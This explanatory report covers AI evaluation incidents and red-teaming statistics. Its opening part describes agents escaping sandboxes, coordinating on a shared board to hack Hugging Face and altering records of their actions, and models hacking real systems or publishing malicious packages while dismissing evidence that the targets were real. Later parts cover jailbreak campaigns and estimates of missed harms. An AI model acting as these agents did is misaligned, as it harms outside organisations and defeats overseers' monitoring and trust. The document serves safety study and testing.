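There was also some warning about behaviour. Epoch AI mentions that the AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the evaluation system itself. Fortune (2026) reports that in May OpenAI described another internal model that got round its sandbox to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, instead of in an internal Slack channel. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

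Some people inside OpenAI may have foreseen the outcome more directly. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources said the company had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Testing and security staff were reportedly "unsurprised" but alarmed. People often remember their predictions as clearer than they were, so a dated copy of the warning would be much better evidence.

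In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to alter the records of what they had done. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. Her list is compatible with Epoch AI's argument, which was about how well a model can hack, because most of her surprises were about how agents behave in a group.

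The group's contribution is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. But the investigators could not run the research model again, so they could not compare these agents with ones that were unable to communicate. A single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first serious flaw in the site's software, so a smaller break-in might have happened without the board.

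#### The security engineers' answer

Many security engineers regard the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the agents had separate sandboxes but could all write to one service, often with the same credentials, so the first message board required no hacking. Horatau argues that most of what OpenAI reported as a capability of the models depended on both the models and the environment they ran in.

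Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a service with internet access. People or other software could have fetched the packages and put them where the agents had read-only access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also traces the escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed.

This criticism is persuasive about prevention, since agents without internet access could not have reached Hugging Face, but it is less persuasive as a claim that OpenAI ignored the danger. On 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, warned in a public talk that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it ran on, and he explained how OpenAI's sandboxes would make this harder. The Stack argues that the company strengthened each sandbox but overlooked the service that connected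 them.

OpenAI had measured the models' hacking skills, and it says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Someone who put the two sets of results together could have predicted an escape, because a model that finds unknown flaws in real software might also find them in the sandbox software. OpenAI had not treated large numbers of persistent agents and a shared service as one risk. The skill tests gave little reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise an attack, but the training records from May gave some reason to expect it. Reading those records would have been more useful than running another test of hacking skill.

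The incident is only a partial example of compositional risk. Spera's proof concerns parts that are each safe alone, but the package service had serious flaws of its own. A thorough security test might have found those flaws without any agents present.

### What the missing safeguards might have done

ExploitGym measures capability, and nobody was testing whether OpenAI's safeguards could withstand an attack, so the incident does not show that a red team missed a weakness in a public product. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the activity. When it replayed transcripts from the incident, its classifiers flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe, and a second model that reviews risky actions flagged most of the dangerous ones. In another test, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

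The claim is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues also thought it likely that the hacking classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, called some of them preliminary and already knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave some agents misbehaving when there are tens of thousands of them. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, although they might achieve much less than 700 could.

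Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such estimates call for some caution, because when Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the most serious one. They had concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

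### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and the company reported a fourth in September. In each case, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model worked alone, and none had to break out of a sandbox to get online. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. In September, it decided this description had been too generous. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet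 when it published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.

Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us" that misbehaviour this severe was present. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the set limits and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. At a rate of 80%, three runs would all miss the problem less than 1% of the time. Anthropic modelled the exercise on an incident it already knew about, so the rate might have been lower in an exercise designed before the incident. Even so, the company would probably have learned more from a few runs of the right scenario than from many runs of its usual tests.

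Other organisations have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, deliberately given internet access, took actions the testers had not authorised. Keeping models offline therefore can't fully solve the problem, because some tests need a connection. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

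### Testing the environment along with the model

A team that tests capable agents should treat the test environment, the number of agents and the surrounding services as part of the system under test. As with combinations of tools, the team can start from a forbidden outcome, such as an agent reaching a computer outside the exercise, and work backwards to the services that might help an agent get there. OpenAI's package service would have been an obvious candidate even without a known flaw, because every agent could use it and it could reach the internet.

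The team should also check whether agents that are supposed to be separate can communicate. A simple way is to leave a harmless marker where one run can write, then see whether another run can read it. This would probably have exposed the first message board's channel in OpenAI's environment before any agent used it.

The number of agents matters because one agent can start something that many others join. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. A trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a full run with 20,000 would have about an 86% chance. The behaviour was probably more common than this, since agents started several boards in July alone. A trial with a few thousand agents might therefore well have revealed it.

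Such a trial should use a closed copy of the environment, with an imitation internet and fake credentials that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. It should give agents as much time as the real evaluation does and include some impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that used more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board, so a short trial on solvable tasks could easily have missed the problem.

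Even when the safeguards that block actions are off, a classifier can still record dangerous actions and alert staff without changing the score. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A team should also repeat the trial after any repair to the environment, before restarting the full evaluation.

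## Estimating what the testing missed

A red team may make thousands of attempts on a product that will handle billions of requests. Statisticians can use a sample to estimate what a much larger one would contain, and four of their methods suit red-teaming. These methods estimate how common a harm could be if no test produced it, how likely the next successful attack is to belong to a new class, how bad the worst of many more requests would be, and how much more the team would find with further attempts.

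### No harm in 520 trials

Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true rate of harmful replies is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 520 refusals is (1 − *p*)<sup>520</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.57%, or one in 174, because at that rate the chance of 520 refusals is 5%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* when *n* trials produce no harm, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives 0.58% for 520 trials.

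A model whose rate of harmful replies is well below the bound can still do a lot of harm. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 tests 59.4% of the time, and calls such a pass a false certification. Given a million similar requests, the same model would produce about 1,000 harmful replies.

| True rate of harm | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials | Trials needed to cut the chance to about 5% |
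|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Finding no failures in that many prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000.

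The calculation fails if the trials are not independent, and many prompts in a typical test set are variations on one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation.

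Testers also have to use the same unit in the numerator and denominator of a failure rate. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts got Claude 2 to give a reply rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

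### What counts as one trial

An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. For a second independent trial, Kaur requires a different tester to start fresh, with no shared notes.

Some impressive null results look weaker when each firm or participant is treated as one independent trial. Four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a fifth similar firm would succeed is about 53%, because at that rate all four firms would still fail 5% of the time. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, none of about 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. The upper bound there is 1.6%, or up to about 16 successes among 1,000 similar attackers.

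On the other hand, one skilled campaign can be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Its value depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against a vulnerable system, *q*<sub>1</sub>, and against an acceptable one, *q*<sub>0</sub>. After *n* failed campaigns, the odds that the system is vulnerable change by a factor of

((1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>))<sup>*n*</sup>

If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a system is vulnerable by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence when distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, even five failures divide the odds by less than eight. A high attack success rate is therefore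 not enough to make a team's failures informative.

Organisers can estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> by having teams test a positive control, a system that the organisers know to be vulnerable but the testers do not. Suppose ten teams attack a model with a planted weakness and only three find it. If one such team then failed to find a similar weakness in the real target, the odds that the target has one would fall by at most 30%. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often testers find the weakness. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes this rate.

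The control also has limits. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may hide a weakness that the control showed openly. The rate for acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because nobody can be sure that a system is acceptable.

### The chance that the next success is something new

Most red teams find some successful attacks, and the pattern of those successes can help estimate what they missed. The statistician I. J. Good published one method, the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If *f*<sub>1</sub> classes of attack appeared exactly once among *n* successes, the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*.

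Suppose 200 successful attacks fall into 40 vulnerability classes, 12 of which appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next success belongs to a new class is 12/200, or 6%. This works because each success can be treated in turn as the next one and compared with the other 199. For 12 of the 200, the other 199 don't include the same class, so it would have been new.

If each successful attack has a 6% chance of belonging to a new class, the chance of finding at least one new class in the next 20 successes is 1 − 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 71%. The 6% estimate depends on how finely the team divides its classes. If the team sorted the same 200 attacks into six broad classes, each class might appear several times, and the estimate would drop to zero without any change in the system.

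#### From rainforests to software

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds other software many altered inputs to try to make it fail. He ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it was below one in a million.

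The fuzzer caused no crashes in a week. The estimate still gave an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one, because a first crash would have counted as a new species. The estimate was also much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which testers often use to decide when to stop. At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied that the next would take about 15 minutes.

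Related formulas estimate how many classes are still missing and what further work would find. If *f*<sub>2</sub> classes appeared exactly twice, the number missing is roughly *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). With 12 classes seen once and, say, eight seen twice, the estimate is 144/16, or nine, which ecologists treat as a minimum. Under the formulas in *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), another 200 successes should reveal about seven of the nine and cut the chance of a new class from 6% to about 1.6%. A team can weigh that improvement against the cost of the work.

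The number of classes that testing missed is harder to estimate reliably than the chance of meeting one, because the number depends on how people count. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, wrote a program that adds a new flawed module to itself each time it runs, and proved that it has infinitely many vulnerabilities under the rules of the main public catalogue. They designed it to do this, so the proof is not evidence that ordinary software has endless flaws. But red teams face a similar counting problem, since every rewording of a jailbreak could count as another jailbreak. They also have to allow for the fact that attackers use only a small share of the flaws that exist, fewer than 6% of the published ones by estimates the paper cites.

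#### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate applies only to the people or tools that produced the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make this point about software. If beta testers found the problems in the sample, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. If a fuzzer produced the sample, it describes what the fuzzer will find, and a defect that is rare for the fuzzer may be common for users. Similarly, 200 successes by hired experts help predict what those experts would find next, but they are a poor guide to what a fraud gang would find.

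The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, samples of 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. A team has only one sample, so it can't rely on 6% as an upper bound.

The possible error is large at the sample sizes that red teams usually have. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is no more than

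1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

For 200 successes and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true chance as high as 42% when the estimate is 6%. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 10,000 successes. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, without assumptions about how common the classes are, no method can always estimate the unseen share accurately relative to its size, for example by distinguishing 0.6% from 0.06%. Good–Turing can do this when there is a long tail of rare classes, but fails when frequencies drop off quickly.

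The calculation needs a record of every success, including repeats, so the way results are recorded can also ruin it. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each weakness discourages people from reporting repeats. If a team deletes duplicates from its list of 40 classes, each class appears once and the estimate becomes 100%.

The most serious problem for red-teaming is that testers build on attacks that worked, so their successes are not independent draws. A trained attacker that has settled on one formula would produce hardly any classes that appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero however many other weaknesses remained. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts to its results. An engineer who relied on them might end a campaign that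 needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

The opposite error occurs when one input reveals many new classes at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a single input enters an unexplored part of a program and adds about 1,000 elements that no other input has reached. The estimated probability of a discovery then rises above ten, although a probability cannot exceed one. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element. This reduced the median error to a fifth in tests on real software. A red team should likewise count an attack once even if it contains five techniques that no other attack used.

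If a class has appeared only once, the team may also understand it too poorly to trust their fix. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to this problem by estimating how much of a system's use will fall in situations with too few examples, including none. It notes that researchers have seldom connected such estimates to the risks of deploying machine-learning systems.

### Forecasting the worst of many more requests

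Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when the request is repeated. A request's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. Two requests that have not produced the behaviour in testing may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first is far more likely to produce it after release.

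The method looks for a pattern in the highest probabilities. It converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the share *S* of requests above a high score often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. One request in *n* should then score above −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

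An example with round numbers makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose the fitted line puts the top request in 100 at a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the top request in 1,000 at 10<sup>−4</sup>. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If the line continues, the exponent will halve again with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Probability for the most dangerous request | Basis |
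|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The testers would probably have seen no harmful replies, yet they would expect a fairly reliable jailbreak among 100,000 requests. Small probabilities can also add up without any reliable jailbreak. If each of 100,000 requests had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply would be about 63%.

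#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of the requests and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

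Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests targeted one exact harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead counted any reply that contained a key word, which required at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would get such a reply more than half the time.

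A red team can use the method to plan its work as well as to estimate risk. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether a fixed budget would find a more dangerous request if spent on many attacks by a cheap model or on fewer by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time.

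None of the forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require extending them by six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive.

#### When the line bends

Newer results on real users' prompts are less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts labeled toxic in a dataset and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

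The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same collection, so a change in users did not cause the failure. One explanation Schwarzer and Niekum give for such errors is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of input. To demonstrate this, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, but a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. A test large enough to include the rare kind of input helps, but more careful curve-fitting does not.

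In contrast, Jones and colleagues generated their requests for each substance by giving the same model the same instruction, which probably made the requests unusually uniform. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a successful forecast on similarly favourable data. It used 30% of its 7,725 prompts to predict risks in the other 70%, but the prompts were 25 paraphrases each of only 309 requests. If the random split was by paraphrase rather than by request, nearly every request was in both parts.

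Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained small models so that the line fitted the models' worst failures better, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. These results are promising, but Schwarzer and Niekum caution that a model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer. They tested new prompts only of the kinds used in training, so the method does not yet address kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

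### Counting strategies until the first jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to break each of two models. With a set of harmful tasks, testers can instead draw a discovery curve, which shows the share of tasks for which they have found a jailbreak after each new strategy. If *D*(*s*) is the share after *s* strategies, adding up *D*(1) to *D*(10) gives a single score that is higher when testers find jailbreaks sooner.

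Suppose testers try ten strategies on 100 tasks for each of two models, and the score is the sum of the cumulative success rates after each strategy. On the first model, the first strategy breaks 50 tasks and the other nine add nothing, so the score is 10 × 0.5 = 5. On the second, each strategy breaks five more tasks, so the score is 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 0.50 = 2.75. Both models end with a success rate of 50%, but the second model's rate is still rising, so an eleventh strategy would probably break more tasks.

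Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used such curves to test AI agents that have tools. Their automated attacker invents an innocent-looking persona, divides a harmful task into phases and adapts its messages when the agent refuses. They gave it 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks, with up to ten strategies for each prompt and ten turns for each strategy. They also scored from 0 to 100 how fully the agents carried out the harmful tasks:

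| Agent's model | Original prompt, no strategy | Up to five strategies | Up to ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The second five strategies added three to five points for every model, so a team that stopped after the first five would have underestimated the harm. A team that used only the original prompts would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash as the worst of the five models, although Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 were much easier for a persistent attacker to exploit.

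Some tasks will remain unbroken when the budget runs out, and testers may abandon others early. Talokar and colleagues handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial. It calculates the share of tasks that survive each strategy, using only those still under test, and multiplies the shares. Suppose the first strategy breaks 20 of 100 tasks, testers then drop 40 of the remaining 80 to save time, and the second strategy breaks 10 of the last 40. The simple success rate is 30%, but it counts the dropped tasks as unbroken even though testers never tried the second strategy on them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 40%.

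The correction fails if the dropped tasks differ from the rest. The estimate will be too high if testers give up on the hardest tasks, and too low if they skip tasks that look easy.

A curve also depends on the attacker used. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, five strategies from an older automated attacker designed for chatbots scored only 2.2, compared with 28.0 for the new attacker. A curve that levels off may therefore mean that the attacker has no more effective strategies to try. The curve also can't show whether an eleventh strategy would succeed on a task where the first ten failed, or whether no strategy ever would.

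### When future attacks differ from the test

All four calculations assume that future attacks will be much like the test attacks. Kaur shows that if a harm occurs only with requests that make up almost none of the test and almost all of real use, a clean test result sets no upper bound on the harm after release. Kaur also found that the prompts in two popular sets of harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

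A new feature can break the assumption. Suppose a model passes 520 text-only tests, and text attacks actually succeed one time in 1,000. Its developer then lets users upload images. If 5% of later attacks use images and half of those succeed, the overall rate is (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 2.6%. That is more than four times the bound of 0.57%, even though the testers calculated the bound correctly. Once attackers learn that images work, far more than 5% of attacks will use them.

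The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly change what it finds. An estimate based on one team's results may therefore fail to predict what another team would find, let alone what criminals with different skills and aims would find.

Combined risks are hard to estimate because their parts can look harmless in the data. A count of successful attacks would have left out the two flaws in ChatGPT agent until testers combined them with a hijack. Scoring rules also leave gaps because, as Böhme points out, statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that the checking software can recognise.

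This limit also applies to the Good–Turing estimate, which covers only new classes of attack that the same testers could have found in the same system but happened to miss. A class that depends on a feature added next month could not have appeared among the 200 successes, so the 6% does not include it. The numbers are therefore most reliable for known classes of attack and for rare classes that the test could have reached.

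Checking that test prompts resemble real ones is worthwhile, but the tests can still miss the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily similar by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale.

Testers can sometimes anticipate a new feature by extrapolation if it extends something they can already vary, such as prompt length in many-shot attacks. They cannot do this for a feature with no smaller version to test, such as a model's first ability to speak.

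A team can use attacks it has already found to test how accurate its estimates remain when attacks change. It can set aside all successful attacks from the past three months, or those that used one feature, and use the rest to estimate the chance that another success would belong to a new class. If the older attacks give an estimate of 6% but 20% of the later successes belong to new classes, the team has evidence that attacks are changing faster than its method assumes. It should repeat the test for several periods and features, since a single difference may be due to chance.

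## Judging a red-team report and deciding on release

People who approve or judge a release often get a sentence or two about red-teaming instead of data that would support an estimate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Readers therefore have to judge for themselves how much a short statement can support.

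### Reading "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours"

Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5 is a good example, partly because news outlets described it differently. Kovacs attributed the 1,000 hours of testing to an external bug bounty, which matches Anthropic's own account. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributed them to internal and external testers together. Quartz (2026) reported thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations. A reader should start with the developer's own document, because 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders is different evidence from the same amount by staff who know the design.

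The bounty tested Fable 5's safeguards against hacking before the release on 9 June 2026. It didn't cover the biology safeguards or the classifier that Anthropic added in July. The 1,000-hour total also doesn't show how many people took part, how skilled they were, or what they could see when an attempt failed.

Participants succeeded only if they found a method that let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. A method that unlocked only one kind of attack would not have counted. This definition gave participants little reason to look for combined attacks, because an attack built from requests that the safeguards are meant to allow is not a jailbreak. Participants also had little reason to report a harm that Anthropic had not listed.

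The sentence therefore supports, at most, roughly the claim that before release, participants in one paid programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and none reported a method that unlocked its hacking abilities in general. This is useful evidence, because if people like these found a universal jailbreak once every 100 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be less than one in 20,000. But the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 334 hours, and a hundred hobbyists could put in that much time in an evening. Jailbreaks could be even more frequent than this limit suggests, because the calculation treats every hour as an independent trial.

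Anthropic did not claim more than this. VKTR notes that at launch the company acknowledged that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

### A checklist for a null result

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each category of harm before using a null result to argue that a model is safe. Most are statistical, such as what counts as one trial and how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be vulnerable. One field covers attacks from families the developer kept out of the test, but none covers combinations.

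The checklist below condenses the template and adds questions about the version tested, the testers' access, new attacks and combined risks. The right-hand column applies it to the external jailbreak testing in OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Which harm did testers look for? | Behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, including help with hacking |
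| Which version did they attack? | Astra before release, with its safeguards on |
| What could they see? | Which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt |
| What counts as one trial, and how many were there? | One firm's campaign; four firms |
| What counted as success, and how often did it happen? | A jailbreak that unlocked prohibited behaviour and preserved the model's ability; none |
| How often do these testers find a planted weakness? | Unknown |
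| Did they look beyond a dated list of known attacks, and how new were their finds? | OpenAI replayed earlier jailbreaks and ran new searches, which found more; their novelty is unclear |
| Which combinations did they run from end to end? | Unknown |
| What is the strongest claim this supports? | Four specialist firms found no qualifying jailbreak, though a fifth might |

OpenAI defined success clearly, which many developers don't do. The most important missing figure is how often the firms find a planted weakness, because without it their four failures are hard to interpret.

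An "unknown" is a reason to ask the developer, who may have done the work without reporting it. Kaur points out that companies already hold most of the data the template requires. A useful answer about combinations would name the forbidden outcomes, the sets of tools or requests that testers ran together, and the smallest set that caused each failure.

### How much evidence a release needs

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur expresses this as a loss ratio, *L*, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at or below 1/*L*. If the odds before testing are *O*, the tests have to multiply them by a factor no larger than

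τ = 1/(*LO*)

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. To justify release, the tests must lower those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of one in 100 and "acceptable" means half that, 915 independent prompts with no failures would be enough. If the unsafe rate were one in 10,000 and the acceptable rate again half that, the regulator would need 92,097. Three independent expert campaigns that all failed to break the system would also be enough, if such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones.

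The formula helps to locate disagreements. Two people can accept the same test results and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Someone who treats an unsafe release as infinitely bad could never approve any release, however many tests the model passed. Kaur recommends that developers publish their criteria before testing, which would also make it harder to lower the standard once a launch date is close.

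### Planning for an attack that testers missed

A developer can also prepare in case testers missed something. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In it, a hypothetical developer tests before release, keeps testing afterwards and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month.

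Staged access limits the damage from a missed attack. Anthropic staged access to its June 2026 models by user and by topic. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, after rewriting the biology classifier's rules with expert advice, Anthropic allowed many more health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company planned to give professional researchers access through a separate programme. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, but releasing it without one left biologists with a model that was of little use for their work.

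Bounties can continue after launch, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. Alongside its new bounty for Fable 5, Anthropic announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur criminal might pay.

Monitoring can find attacks that nobody reports. According to VKTR, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days. When the company learns of a new jailbreak, it can in principle search those records for other people who used it. Attacks spread over several accounts are harder to find this way, and the records need protection.

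The last resort is to withdraw the model, which is easier if the developer has planned for a partial withdrawal. In June, Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone. A developer could instead prepare to send requests on one topic to a weaker model or restrict that topic to verified users. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release.

### One estimate from effort, attackers and patching

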